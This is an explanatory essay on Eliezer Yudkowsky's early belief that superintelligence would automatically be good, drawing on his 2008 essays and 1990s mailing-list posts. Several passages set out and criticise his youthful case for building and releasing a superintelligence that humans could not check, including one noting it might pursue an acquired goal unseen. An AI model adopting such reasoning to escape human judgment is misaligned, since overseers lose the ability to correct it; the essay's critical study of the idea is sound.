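# Yudkowsky's early belief that superintelligence would be automatically good, and how he abandoned it

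## The 2008 essays and the terms they use

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence who argues that a machine much more intelligent than people, built with anything like today's methods, would kill everyone. He and his colleague Nate Soares made this claim the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who reject the book's case, write that the AI safety community has no standard argument and that Yudkowsky is its central figure.

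In the late 1990s Yudkowsky believed that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and do it. He concluded that a superintelligent machine could not be bad, and he planned to spend his life bringing one about. In September and October 2008 he published twelve essays about his intellectual history, most of which concern this belief and how he gave it up. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, one of the twelve, describes his strategy from 1996 to 2000. He wanted a superintelligence of any kind as fast as possible, by any method that might work, and preferably by all of them at once.

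Yudkowsky was born on 11 September 1979, according to the encyclopedia entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, so he was sixteen or seventeen when he took up the project and just twenty-nine when he began to publish the essays. He was self-taught and worked outside the universities. In 2000 he helped to found the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a non-profit organisation that set out to build superintelligent AI. Its first funder was Brian Atkins. *That Tiny Note of Discord* recounts how Yudkowsky began to wonder what Atkins would want from the machine he was paying for.

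The essays appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, founded the blog. According to *Rationality: Abridged*, a reader's summary of his blog writing, Yudkowsky posted there daily for about two years and later posted on his own site, Less Wrong, which now also hosts the old posts.

### The twelve essays

GreaterWrong (2008), an alternative site for reading Less Wrong, lists each month's posts with their dates. All dates below are in 2008, and a dagger marks the seven essays in which Yudkowsky tells the story of the belief.

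1. † *My Childhood Death Spiral*, 15 September. How he came to prize intelligence above experience and wisdom, and what he concluded about the morals of a superintelligence.
2. *My Best and Worst Mistake*, 16 September. Why he refused for years to define intelligence.
3. † *Raised in Technophilia*, 17 September. His childhood trust in technology, and the first crack in it.
4. *A Prodigy of Refutation*, 18 September. How his skill at defeating other people's ideas led him to trust his own.
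5. † *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, 19 September. The belief in its most elaborate form.
6. † *That Tiny Note of Discord*, 23 September. A small doubt that came to him in 2000.
7. † *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, 24 September. How he went on repairing his plans when he might have dropped them.
8. † *My Naturalistic Awakening*, 25 September. The idea that ended the belief.
9. *The Level Above Mine*, 26 September. How he measures himself against E. T. Jaynes, who wrote on probability theory, and the mathematician John Conway.
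10. † *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, 30 September. What he saw when he looked back at his early proposals, and his decision to stop.
11. *Beyond the Reach of God*, 4 October. A thought experiment about a universe in which nothing protects anyone.
12. *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, 5 October. How probability theory became the standard for his own work.

Among the essays without a dagger, *My Best and Worst Mistake*, *A Prodigy of Refutation* and *My Bayesian Enlightenment* are mostly about his habits of thought, which are relevant to the belief, but they don't tell its story. *The Level Above Mine* is about talent. *Beyond the Reach of God* discusses a more general optimism that Yudkowsky found beneath his old views, and comes after the story ends.

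Yudkowsky published other posts during the series. Between the fifth and sixth essays he wrote about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and before the tenth he posted two pieces on the abilities of business elites and of AI scientists. An older list of the essays, the LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, has eleven instead of twelve because it leaves out *Beyond the Reach of God*. It also dates his final change of mind to 2003, while *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates it to late 2002.

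### Why he waited, and how the posts became a book

By September 2008 Yudkowsky had been blogging for almost two years and had only hinted at an embarrassing error in his past. He explains the delay in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. The error concerned the nature of morality, and he wanted readers to have his essays on metaethics first, so that they could see for themselves that his younger self was wrong. Metaethics is the part of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Those essays took up much of the summer of 2008 and include *No License To Be Human*, which he posted on 20 August. At one point Yudkowsky stops listing the faults in his old argument and leaves the rest as an exercise for the reader.

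He had other reasons for writing. In *My Best and Worst Mistake*, he says that one of his main purposes on the blog was to leave a trail to a place he had reached partly by luck, so that others would need less luck to get there. In *The Level Above Mine*, he imagines a younger and abler reader who would benefit from warnings about Yudkowsky's mistakes. *That Tiny Note of Discord* is aimed particularly at the would-be AI builders he kept meeting, who had clever reasons for not thinking about how to make AI safe. The essays are therefore argument as well as memoir, and he had already decided what the events meant when he wrote them.

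In 2015 the twelve essays became part of a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, edited by Rob Bensinger. Its online edition, *Rationality: A-Z*, describes the collection as an edited and reorganised version of posts from 2006 to 2009. The essays form Part X, "Yudkowsky's Coming of Age". They are numbers 292 to 303 in the collection and fill pages 1535 to 1601, according to a 2016 post by the *Rationality Reading Group*. The Less Wrong blurb, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (2017), presents them as a last illustration of "the dynamics of irrational belief", with Yudkowsky himself as the example.

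The wording of the essays changed slightly between the blog and the book. In *My Best and Worst Mistake*, for example, "yesterday" became "last chapter". Other changes are more likely to mislead readers. In the blog version of *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky meets "the concept of the Singularity" in 1996, while the book has "intelligence explosion" in the same place. The book also has him announcing in 2001 that MIRI will start coding once it has the money, years before any organisation had that name. A stray "Singularity" remains in the book's text of *That Tiny Note of Discord*. The blog versions are a better source than the book for the vocabulary Yudkowsky used in the 1990s, and writing from that time is better still.

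### Past selves by year

Yudkowsky often calls his earlier self "I", but he also uses names like Eliezer1997 and Eliezer2000, with the year as a subscript, as if they were separate characters with their own views. Eliezer1996 discovers the Singularity, Eliezer1997 constructs the argument, and Eliezer2001 still hasn't admitted that Eliezer1997 was mistaken in any important way. Several essays open by reminding the reader where they "last left" one of these characters.

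Referring to his past self in the third person lets Yudkowsky present a bad argument in the voice of the self who believed it, then comment on it from outside. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he tries to recall how he once failed to notice that humanity's survival might be at stake, finds that he can't reconstruct his thinking, and remarks that there is a reason he refers to his past self this way. He treats his 2008 self similarly, signing the last essay "Eliezer2008" and hoping that some later Eliezer will find him an imbecile too.

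The device has two drawbacks as a historical record. First, the speeches of Eliezer1997 are in quotation marks, but Yudkowsky wrote them in 2008. He says in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* that he does not trust his reconstruction of his earlier thinking and that rereading his early writing is too painful. Second, the dates are uncertain. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he says he remembers the important events but is unsure of their order, "let alone what year", and that people who were present have already corrected him once.

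### Terms

A *superintelligence* is a mind much more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. This definition doesn't specify what the mind wants, and the dispute is about whether enough ability would determine that.

The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an *intelligence explosion* in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task. If people ever build a machine that is better at it than they are, that machine could design a better one, which could design one better still, and the process might quickly leave human ability far behind. In the 1990s Yudkowsky and his circle called this the *Singularity*. Other people have used that word for several looser ideas about accelerating technology, which is a fair reason to prefer Good's term.

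*Utility* is a number that represents how much someone prefers an outcome. When the outcome is uncertain, decision theorists calculate a choice's *expected utility* by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. The rule is to take the choice with the highest expected utility. For example, a walker facing a 30% chance of rain might give a utility of 10 to staying dry with free hands, 8 to carrying an umbrella whatever the weather, and 0 to getting soaked.

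- Take the umbrella: (0.3 × 8) + (0.7 × 8) = 8
- Leave it at home: (0.3 × 0) + (0.7 × 10) = 7

The walker should take the umbrella. Only the comparison between the sums matters. Adding 100 to all three utilities changes the sums to 108 and 107, and doubling every utility doubles both sums, but the umbrella still has the higher sum. The zero on a scale of utility is therefore a convention, like zero degrees Celsius, and does not mean "worthless". Yudkowsky says that in 1997 he instead thought of utility as an amount of value that an outcome has in itself.

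In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what *is* the case to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining the step. For example, the fact that a dose will kill a patient does not by itself imply that you ought not to give it. The conclusion follows if you add that you ought not to kill patients, but that is another "ought", which also needs support. Philosophers call this the *is-ought gap*. Many of them have tried to close it, but there is no agreement that anyone has succeeded. The gap matters here because the young Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to reach an "ought" by reasoning, without being given one to start from.

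### Timeline, 1996 to 2008

Some of the dates below are based on texts from the time. A mailing-list message of 6 December 1998 (Yudkowsky, 1998) preserves part of Yudkowsky's exchange with the philosopher Nick Bostrom about whether a superintelligence would be moral. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out a design for what he had begun to call Friendly AI, meaning AI deliberately designed to be benevolent. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) revised his account of what such an AI should aim at. Dates marked "2008 essays" in the last column depend on his memory.

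| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Yudkowsky meets the idea of the Singularity and decides to devote his life to creating it | 2008 essays |
| 1997 | He believes that any superintelligence will do what is right, and works out an argument that building one must be right | 2008 essays |
| 1997 or 1998 | A debate about molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) persuades him that intelligent life on Earth could be wiped out; he concludes that AI must come first | 2008 essays |
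| December 1998 | He and Bostrom disagree about whether superintelligence implies morality | Yudkowsky's message of the time |
| 1999 | He favours a large open-source project to build AI, on the model of the Manhattan Project | 2008 essays |
| 2000 | The Singularity Institute begins work | Institutional record |
| 2000 | He starts to ask what morality an AI should have if it finds none by itself | 2008 essays |
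| 2001 | He publishes a design for Friendly AI | *Creating Friendly AI* |
| Late 2002 | He concludes that his design of 1997, so far as it was coherent, would have wiped out humanity | 2008 essays |
| May 2004 | He publishes a new account of what a Friendly AI should aim at | *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* |
| 2006 | He begins to write on Overcoming Bias | Blog archive |
| 15 September to 5 October 2008 | He publishes the twelve essays | GreaterWrong |

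## Until 1996: why intelligence seemed to guarantee goodness

Yudkowsky traces the belief to arguments with his parents. When he questioned Judaism as a child, they told him that logic has limits and that experience would show him Judaism was true. He raised the subject once at school, got a similar response, and gave up. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he recalls that whenever his parents were doing something ill-advised, they likewise told him that maturity and wisdom matter more than intelligence, and that he would understand when he was older. A child can't answer this argument because he doesn't yet have the experience it relies on.

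He concluded that experience was no match for raw intelligence, and he had some grounds for confidence in his own. In 1996 he told a mailing list that at eleven he had scored 670 on the verbal half and 740 on the mathematical half of the SAT, the American college entrance test. By 2008 he thought he had misread his childhood. He wrote that his parents would have beaten an eleven-year-old in any fair mental contest, and that their problem was dysrationalia, a psychologists' term for irrational thinking in people intelligent enough to do better.

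The young Yudkowsky also thought people play intelligence down because it is distributed at birth even more unfairly than wealth or health, and they would rather say it doesn't matter much than face this. He still held this theory in 2008, and it is probably partly true. But it gave him a way to dismiss critics before hearing them out, because he could assume that anyone who told him intelligence wasn't everything was avoiding an unpleasant truth.

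Yudkowsky was a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. He wanted to make everyone more intelligent, himself included, and did not conclude that clever people should rule. "The strong exist to serve the weak," he wrote at the time. He recognised from science fiction the villain who declares himself a superior kind of human, and he took care not to resemble him. In 1996 he met the idea of the Singularity and knew at once that he would spend his life on it. At eleven he had planned to work on nanotechnology, but he now saw it as just a tool that intelligence would produce.

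Yudkowsky calls what happened next a happy death spiral. It begins with the halo effect, the tendency to assume that a thing with one good quality has others. According to LessWrong's *affective death spiral*, the spiral sets in when each nice thing people say about an idea leads, on average, to more than one further nice thing. Nobody has measured this number, but arithmetic shows why the threshold is one. If each compliment prompts 0.8 more, a single compliment leads to a total of five (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ...), and the enthusiasm dies down. If each prompts 1.2 more, every round is bigger than the last, and people eventually run out of true compliments and start making false ones.

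Yudkowsky treats his false beliefs about intelligence as the evidence that he was in a spiral. He suggests that he had entered it by the time he became sure that the speed of light would be no barrier to a superintelligence. In a reply on the blog version of the essay, he adds that intelligence was a "terminal value" to him, meaning that he valued it for its own sake. Once he thought intelligence could do nearly anything, he could easily believe that it could also make its owner good.

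### Friends and enemies of technology

At nine, Yudkowsky read *A Step Farther Out* by Jerry Pournelle, an American science fiction writer who had worked in the aerospace industry. *Raised in Technophilia* describes the book as a reply to people who expected resources to run out and famines to follow, and to people who wanted to regulate nuclear power out of existence. After reading it, Yudkowsky divided the world into two camps. One was the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards since the Dark Ages, and the other was the kind of people who had once opposed smallpox vaccination and anaesthetics in childbirth.

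He especially disliked people who took a middle position, saying that technology has risks as well as benefits and that society must regulate it properly. He thought they said this to look wise, and he became, in his word, "allergized" to it. When he later had reason to worry about a technology himself, supporting anything less than full speed felt like joining them.

Yudkowsky still believed much of this in 2008. In the essay, he defends the distrust of regulators with an estimate that slow approval of medicines by the US Food and Drug Administration prevents about 5,000 casualties a year and causes between 20,000 and 120,000. A reader of the blog version, wumpus, objected that the estimate leaves out worthless medicines that nobody tries to sell because they would never pass. Another, Emiya, noted that the Club of Rome, one of Pournelle's targets, had forecast trouble decades away, while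 Yudkowsky says it predicted famine within years. Yudkowsky does admit a more general error, which was to assume that avoiding everything the bad side did would put him on the good side.

Yudkowsky doesn't blame Pournelle, who often warned that in space, sealing your pressure suit carelessly even once will kill you. But as a boy, Yudkowsky noticed that in the novels this happened to minor characters.

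### The inference and its gap

After Yudkowsky had taken up the Singularity, someone asked him how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral. The questioner said that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, which is a matter of wisdom. His parents had told him almost the same thing. The question probably also reminded him of the talk of risks and benefits that he had learned to despise.

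He took it for denial. He had worked out his own code of ethics by thinking, so intelligence plainly had a great deal to do with ethics. You could not explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee. It seemed to follow that a superintelligence would be supremely moral. His reasoning ran roughly like this:

1. Working out what is right takes intelligence.
2. So a more intelligent mind will be better at working out what is right.
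3. So a superintelligence will behave better than any human.

The first step is true, at least of any ethics that involves reasoning. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a fair example. Two suspects must each decide whether to confess without knowing the other's choice. If both keep silent, each gets one year in prison. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. If both confess, each gets five. Confessing gives a suspect the shorter sentence whatever the other does, so two selfish suspects both confess and serve five years when they could have served one. It takes some intelligence to see why cooperation is worth having here and why it is hard to get. But a suspect who sees this can use it to talk his partner into silence and then confess himself.

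The trouble with the second and third steps is that a capacity morality needs may not be enough to produce it. Surgeons need steady hands, but steady hands don't make someone a surgeon, and a pickpocket can use them too. An intelligent mind will work out what is right only if it looks into the question, and will act on the answer only if it cares about it. Yudkowsky already cared before he started. He used his intelligence to develop his moral code, but he based it partly on a concern for the weak, and he doesn't show that this concern came from intelligence. The people he knew couldn't have corrected him, since they were all human and presumably began with much the same feelings.

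The critic's claim that "Intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person" is false, and Yudkowsky could refute it in a sentence. But refuting it doesn't show that intelligence guarantees goodness, because intelligence could affect goodness without guaranteeing it. Yudkowsky knew that disproving one view doesn't prove another. In December 1996 he explained to the same mailing list that when he found a flaw in someone's picture of superintelligence, he had refuted that picture whether or not his own was right.

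In the most popular comment on the 2008 essay, a reader called TGGP has a cow say the line about supermorality as a bolt enters its brain. Yudkowsky replied that comments like this had taught his younger self to associate the objection with bad surface analogies. He had found such arguments easy to defeat, but had been less good at rebuilding them into stronger ones. Another reader, JimmyH, offered a stronger version. Suppose the cow reasons that intelligence helps it get what it wants, so a much greater intelligence will bring about more of what it wants. Humans are a counterexample, because they are far more intelligent than cows and want something else. JimmyH's version seems to me to identify correctly what is wrong with the inference, and the only part of the analogy it relies on is that two minds may have different goals.

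### A word without a definition

Yudkowsky might have noticed the gap sooner if he had said what he meant by "intelligence". *My Best and Worst Mistake* explains why he refused to define it. As he saw it, AI researchers would define intelligence as something like logical reasoning, build a simple program that did it, and announce that they had built intelligence. He wanted a mind that could design nanotechnology, and had an intuitive picture of something powerful enough to take stars apart for raw material. A definition might have distracted him from that picture. He had also seen projects fail because their builders insisted on elegant mathematics, and he decided that no neat equation would capture real intelligence.

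The refusal did him some good. Because he expected no simple answer, he read widely in cognitive psychology, neuroanatomy and evolutionary biology, and he didn't rush to build his first idea. The essay's moral is that what you end up doing matters more than your clever reason for doing it, since he learned those sciences even though his reason for studying them was bad.

Leaving "intelligence" undefined also let him reason loosely. Yudkowsky compares his position to that of someone discussing fire before anyone knows about molecules. Such a person is right to say "that orangey-bright thing" and keep investigating, but shouldn't draw firm conclusions yet. Yudkowsky drew one anyway, using a word whose meaning could shift. "Intelligence" could include self-knowledge and moral insight when he argued that it makes people good, but mean the power to dismantle stars when he predicted what a machine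 would have. The first meaning makes the link with goodness plausible, but nothing shows that a machine with the power to dismantle stars would also have self-knowledge and moral insight, and that power alone is no reason to expect goodness.

### What he wrote in 1996

The posts he wrote at seventeen contain a more careful argument than the one about the chimpanzee. On 18 November 1996, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) announced two new web pages to the Extropians list, a mailing list for transhumanists. The first page was about how far beings smarter than humans would be beyond our understanding, and it included an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. The second was a guide to enhancing human intelligence. The original text of the first page is hard to recover, because a commenter on the Less Wrong post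 *Timeline of Major Eliezer Yudkowsky Publications* could find no version older than one Yudkowsky had updated in 2000. Some of the 1996 wording survives because he quoted it on the list.

Two weeks later the list was arguing about people like him. In *Singularity-worship*, Eric Watt Forste (1996) quoted a complaint by Anders Sandberg, another member, that the Singularity had no better support than the inevitable dictatorship of the proletariat. Forste compared the Singularity to the Rapture and added that even people who agreed on what it meant disagreed on whether it would be good.

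Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, replied the same day, 2 December. He wrote that whether the "Powers" (superintelligent beings) would be ethical was a question for after the Singularity, and that all anyone needed to know beforehand was the answer, "of course". The 2008 essays attribute this belief to Eliezer1997, which is slightly too late. Unlike in his later plans, he put enhancing human intelligence first and AI last, because he doubted that an unenhanced human could design an AI. He was already warning that nanotechnology would turn the Earth into "gray goo", though he later remembered first noticing a threat to all intelligent life in 1997 or 1998.

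A few hours later, Yudkowsky was less sure, and admitted that he couldn't disprove the idea of Powers not bound by ethics. He thought that whether a Power obeyed the ethics it discovered would depend on how far it could redesign itself and on how its "pleasure centers" fitted into its mind. He still thought that any Power smart enough to be a serious threat would be bound by them, but called this his "professional opinion".

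Damien Sullivan (1996), writing as Twirlip of Greymist, asked who was supposed to be doing the valuing. For Sullivan, the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed Sullivan, so why should the Meaning of Life be the same for every observer? On 3 December Yudkowsky answered with the fullest statement of his position in the thread:

1. People act on goals, and it pays to ask whether a goal is justified. There is no point in crossing the room for a tissue if you have one at hand.
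2. Most goals serve other goals. You want the tissue to blow your nose, and you want to blow your nose to stop an itch. The chain usually ends in something that evolution or upbringing put there, and neither of them justified it.
3. The Meaning of Life would be a goal that justifies itself. Like a First Cause, it would depend on nothing else, and so it would not depend on the observer.
4. A mind far beyond ours would question all its goals automatically. It would therefore form the idea of such a goal and, if it couldn't yet find it, adopt the interim goal of looking.
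5. So far as this goal could override the mind's built-in goals, the mind would be ethical.

This argument tries to close the gap. The second step explains why a reflective mind might become dissatisfied with its original goals, and the fourth gives it a reason to look into morality at all. But the third step only describes a self-justifying goal. When another member objected on 5 December that the phrase was meaningless, because justification is a relation between two different things, Yudkowsky replied that one could say the same of reference, yet some sentences refer to themselves. This answers the objection well, but it doesn't show that any goal justifies itself, and his example, the reason why anything exists at all, isn't a goal.

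The fifth step, like his post of the night before, leaves open that a mind might find the Meaning of Life and still follow its built-in goals. He nevertheless ended the message by saying that the Powers would be ethical and wouldn't kill anybody. That conclusion also depended on his belief that human lives have objective meaning, for which he said he had unpublished reasons. If they had none, he wrote, then ethically speaking he didn't care whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms. Sullivan replied "I care" on 9 December, and pointed out that Yudkowsky didn't know what the Meaning was but still assumed that a Power which found it would be ethical.

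In the message of 3 December, Yudkowsky also defined smartness as the measure of what you find obvious, what you find obvious in retrospect, what you can invent and what you can comprehend. This fits badly with his 2008 memory of refusing to give a definition, though perhaps he was thinking mainly of mathematical definitions, which this is not. Forste (1996) complained that this measure came with no way of measuring anything, that intelligence was probably a bundle of separate skills, and that life had many meanings.

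In his reply to Forste on 4 December, Yudkowsky insisted that his ideas about smartness were separate from his ideas about ethics. Smartness was the ability to solve a problem, and ethics was about which problem to work on. (The archived copy cuts off the end of his sentence, but the meaning is clear.) This distinction allows an obvious objection to his view, that a machine might be superb at solving problems and work on a terrible one. He seems not to have seen this as a difficulty because he thought "which problem?" was itself a problem with a correct answer, which a smart enough mind would find and adopt. His confidence in 1996 therefore rested on objective morality at least as much as on admiration for intelligence, and the story of the childhood death spiral only partly explains it. In the same reply he said he wouldn't be surprised to find several distinct classes of self-justifying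 goals, but he didn't discuss what would happen if two Powers settled on different ones.

Others on the list took the danger more seriously. Peter McCluskey, whom Sandberg (1996) quoted on 5 December, found the Singularity motivating because one person might determine whether friendly or hostile beings dominated the future. Hara Ra (1996) remarked that the argument turned into theology if you replaced "Powers" with "God". On 31 December, in *Re: Goal-based AI*, Yudkowsky (1996) still defended his advice to give AIs ethics instead of emotion and let them loose. He used "ethics" to mean a self-justifying system of goals and "emotion" to mean a set of priorities left over from evolution.

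### The recollection of 1998

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, sent to the list on 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) described how his interest in the singularity began. He had borrowed *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, from the library. On page 47, Vinge writes that once machines surpass human intelligence, history will reach a kind of singularity, beyond which nobody can extrapolate. Yudkowsky first thought that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published "Staring Into The Singularity", large parts of which he said in 1998 were wrong.

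By 1998, Yudkowsky was bothered by how well his conclusions had suited him. He had been sure that the Powers would be ethical, and had taken this to mean that he would survive and become a Power himself. The new dream had been "suspiciously malleable" to his desires. He would publish a similar diagnosis ten years later, but in 1998 he applied it to only half of the belief. He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that ethical Powers would leave humans alive, since simple efficiency might require taking people apart for their atoms. In 1996 he had connected the two ideas through his belief that human lives have meaning, and he was now willing to accept that life might be meaningless. The change made almost no difference to his plans. He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity would stay about the same if the probabilities of these outcomes varied anywhere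 between 0% and 90%.

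## 1997 to 1999: the argument that building a superintelligence must be right

By 1997 Yudkowsky wanted more than a general sense that superintelligent minds would be good. He set out to prove that people ought to build one, without claiming to know what is good. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he gives the proof to Eliezer1997, who asks whether life has any meaning and replies at once that he doesn't know. He then argues as follows:

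1. Perhaps life has no meaning. In that case the utility of every outcome is zero.
2. If every outcome has a utility of zero, no act is better than any other. This possibility cancels out of any calculation of expected utility, so people can always act as if life has a meaning.
3. Nobody knows what the meaning is. Humans are still arguing about it, so the problem is probably too hard for them.
4. A superintelligence could solve it.
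5. So building a superintelligence is right if anything is.

Eliezer1997 also has an answer for anyone who says that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He argues that they must think either that wiping out humanity is the right thing to do, in which case nobody should object, or that there is no right thing to do, in which case building the machine isn't wrong either.

The argument seems to need very few assumptions. Someone who thinks life is 99% likely to be meaningless should make the same decision as someone who puts the chance at 1%, and neither has to say what the meaning might be. But the conclusion also depends on a superintelligence doing what is right once it has worked out what that is, which Eliezer1997 never states. Yudkowsky writes in 2008 that he did not even think to note this assumption.

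### What he wrote in 1997

Parts of this speech go back to Yudkowsky's messages of 1997. On 5 February he told the Extropians list that if everything turned out to be meaningless, people could commit suicide at leisure, but anyone who killed himself first and turned out to be wrong would feel stupid. He compared this to cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them with later technology, which he thought worth signing up for even at a 10% chance of success. This is sensible advice against doing anything irreversible until you know more. Releasing a superintelligence is also irreversible, so the same advice could have led him to wait.

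In October, *Ethics and Morality* (Yudkowsky, 1997) compared right and wrong to the laws of physics. Quantum physics uses complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. Evolution did not prepare people for such numbers, and nobody can picture 2 + 3*i* cows, but the physics works anyway. Yudkowsky thought ethics was equally independent of human opinion. He wrote that, for all anyone knew, the Holocaust was a wonderful thing and liberty the greatest evil. He said he was putting so much effort into enhancing intelligence because he wanted to find out.

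He also argued that goals are true or false in the same way as opinions. On this view, people who give up a mistaken goal aren't submitting to a higher authority, any more than scientists are when they stop believing that the Earth is flat. This is a good reply to list members who worried about having their goals overruled, but the comparison is incomplete, because a person who learns that a goal is wrong may still want it, while the scientist has only a belief to change.

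### Externalism

On 11 January 1999, in a thread called "Subjective Morality", Yudkowsky set out the three rules of a philosophy he called Externalism:

1. Morality is a reality outside us that doesn't depend on the observer. "What should I do now?" is the same kind of question as "What is the mass of this particle?"
2. Nobody knows what the objective morality is, so anything people say about it is a guess, like any other scientific statement.
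3. Human instincts can't influence it, so it is probably as strange and unintuitive as quantum physics or general relativity.

James Ganong, another member, asked Yudkowsky how he knew that an objective morality existed if nobody knew what it was. Yudkowsky answered the next day that he didn't know, but that he had to make choices and couldn't choose intelligently without assuming that some consequences were better than others. He made no assumption about which ones were better. He also couldn't prove that logic was valid or that the world was real, but he relied on both because he had nothing better. He could act as if morality were objective without believing that it was. This is a stronger position than his 1997 one, because a critic can't defeat it just by pointing out that he had no evidence for objective morality.

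The obvious alternative was to act on the preferences he already had. Yudkowsky refused because they came from evolution, and he trusted its design for his mind no more than its design for his body. Two years earlier, he had asked why the meaning of life should be survival if our genes happen to give survival a value of +42, but death if they give survival a value of −42. He would not give "one arbitrary number" such power over his life.

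Scott Badger shared Yudkowsky's distrust of evolution but not his conclusion. Badger wrote that choices obviously have different consequences, and that this has nothing to do with whether an immutable morality exists. He also wrote that he couldn't rule out God living in a ranch-style house on his side of town, but he wasn't going to start knocking on doors.

Yudkowsky replied that evening with another example, asking whether blowing up a K-Mart, a discount store, is actually wrong or just a matter of taste. He didn't know, so he gave the conclusions that follow from an objective answer priority over any that follow from its being a matter of taste. It's hard to see why he should, since a person whose objection to blowing up shops is only a matter of taste still has a reason to stop the bomber. If morality turned out to be a matter of taste, people would still have things to protect, and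 they could lose those things because of a decision that ignored this possibility.

### Morality as whatever superintelligences choose

Earlier the same day Yudkowsky had tried to sum up the quarrel. The subjectivist, he wrote, thinks he would have found an objective morality by now if there were one, while the objectivist doesn't even understand the problem and wants to try again with a higher IQ. Hal (1999), another member, disagreed with this summary. He questioned whether the term "objective morality" meant anything, since he knew of no definition that wasn't circular. In such a definition, objective morality is a system for telling which actions are moral, and moral actions are the ones in keeping with objective morality.

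Yudkowsky suggested defining objective morality as "the set of choices made by an SI" (superintelligence). He expected superintelligences would either all make the same choice or at least rule out some choices as objectively wrong.

If this is a definition, it guarantees that superintelligences do what is right, but the guarantee is worthless. If a hospital defined good treatment as whatever its newest machine prescribes, the machine would never prescribe bad treatment, but patients could still die of what it prescribed. Yudkowsky's remark about what he expected suggests that he also meant it as a prediction that superintelligences would agree because they had all found the same truth. He put this more clearly in March 1999, when he wrote of having enough superintelligence to arrive at the same truth whatever ideas one started with. In the same message he recognised that other people would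 have to consider whether superintelligences might stay sensitive to their initial conditions.

Agreement among superintelligences would also be weaker evidence than he assumed. None would be likely to destroy its own power supply for no reason, because that would frustrate almost any goal. They could all agree on this without having learned anything about right and wrong.

### The "Meaning of Life" FAQ

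*Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a long web page updated in 2000, was Yudkowsky's fullest presentation of his views for a general reader in these years. He begins by asking about humanity's place in the cosmos. He answers that our role, like that of every other species with technology, is to become or create our successors, and that this will almost certainly happen within the reader's lifetime unless humans blow themselves up first. Later he treats the meaning of life as a practical question about what the intelligent choice is and why anyone should get up in the morning. A reader sums up his answer as the Singularity in a question posted on LessWrong, *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now?*

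The argument is stronger if the question is a practical one. People often have to act before they know what they ultimately want, and finding out more is usually a good next step. A student who can't decide on a career can sensibly choose courses that keep several careers open. Yudkowsky could say that building a superintelligence was humanity's way of finding out. But the student herself will use what she learns. A superintelligence that discovered the meaning of life might keep it to itself, or do something else entirely, and humanity might no longer be able to object.

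He also did not expect humans to check the answer. In December 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that the AI should be smarter than people in every field, including philosophy, so that it would be a better judge than they were. His January summary had been a reply to Billy Brown, who doubted that he could tell a real proof in ethics from a flawed one. That difficulty was a reason to want a smarter judge, but it also meant that people could not tell whether the AI had found the answer or was still pursuing some goal it had acquired along the way.

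### Three hard problems

Eliezer1997 knew that the is-ought gap was an obstacle to his plan, since it seems to rule out reaching an "ought" by pure logic. He replied that the same kind of argument would prove that nothing exists. If causes come only from other causes, and real things only from other real things, there seems to be no way for anything to exist at all. Since something does exist, he thought the argument about "ought" might fail in the same way.

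According to *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, this led him to group three mysteries together:

- the hard problem of consciousness, which is how qualia (the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red) can come from a physical process;
- the hard problem of existence, which is how anything came from nothing;
- the hard problem of morality, which is how to get to an "ought".

Yudkowsky suspected that the problems of morality and consciousness were linked. He considered the felt quality of pleasure one of the best candidates for something desirable in itself, so perhaps nobody could understand morality without first understanding consciousness. Philosophers had failed to solve these problems for 2,500 years, and he thought the solutions couldn't be complicated, so he concluded that they must lie outside human concepts. He was also sure that no computation could produce consciousness.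 He thought it must involve new physics, probably quantum mechanics and perhaps closed timelike curves, which are paths through spacetime that lead back into their own past. In his view, humans couldn't understand this physics even though their brains used it, so they needed a superintelligence.

The message of 5 February 1997 confirms that he connected the three problems at the time. It also contains a version he left out in 2008, in which he proposed to *engineer* a goal that justifies itself. This would require solving the problem of the First Cause, to make things that justify themselves, and solving consciousness, because a goal needs a purpose, a purpose needs an agent, and an agent needs subjective experience. He put the chance of success between 20% and 70%, depending on his mood.

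He said he spoke of engineering because he had nothing to point to. Anyone can see that the universe exists and that people have experiences, so there is something to explain, but he had no comparable example of an "ought" that nobody had put there. This admission undermines his 2008 reply to the is-ought objection. We know the argument against existence goes wrong somewhere because we can see that things exist, but we can't check the argument about "ought" in this way.

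His estimate of a 20% to 70% chance of success left a 30% to 80% chance of failure. Failure meant finding that life was meaningless, and he reasoned that nothing would be lost in that case. He didn't consider that the attempt might fail and do harm.

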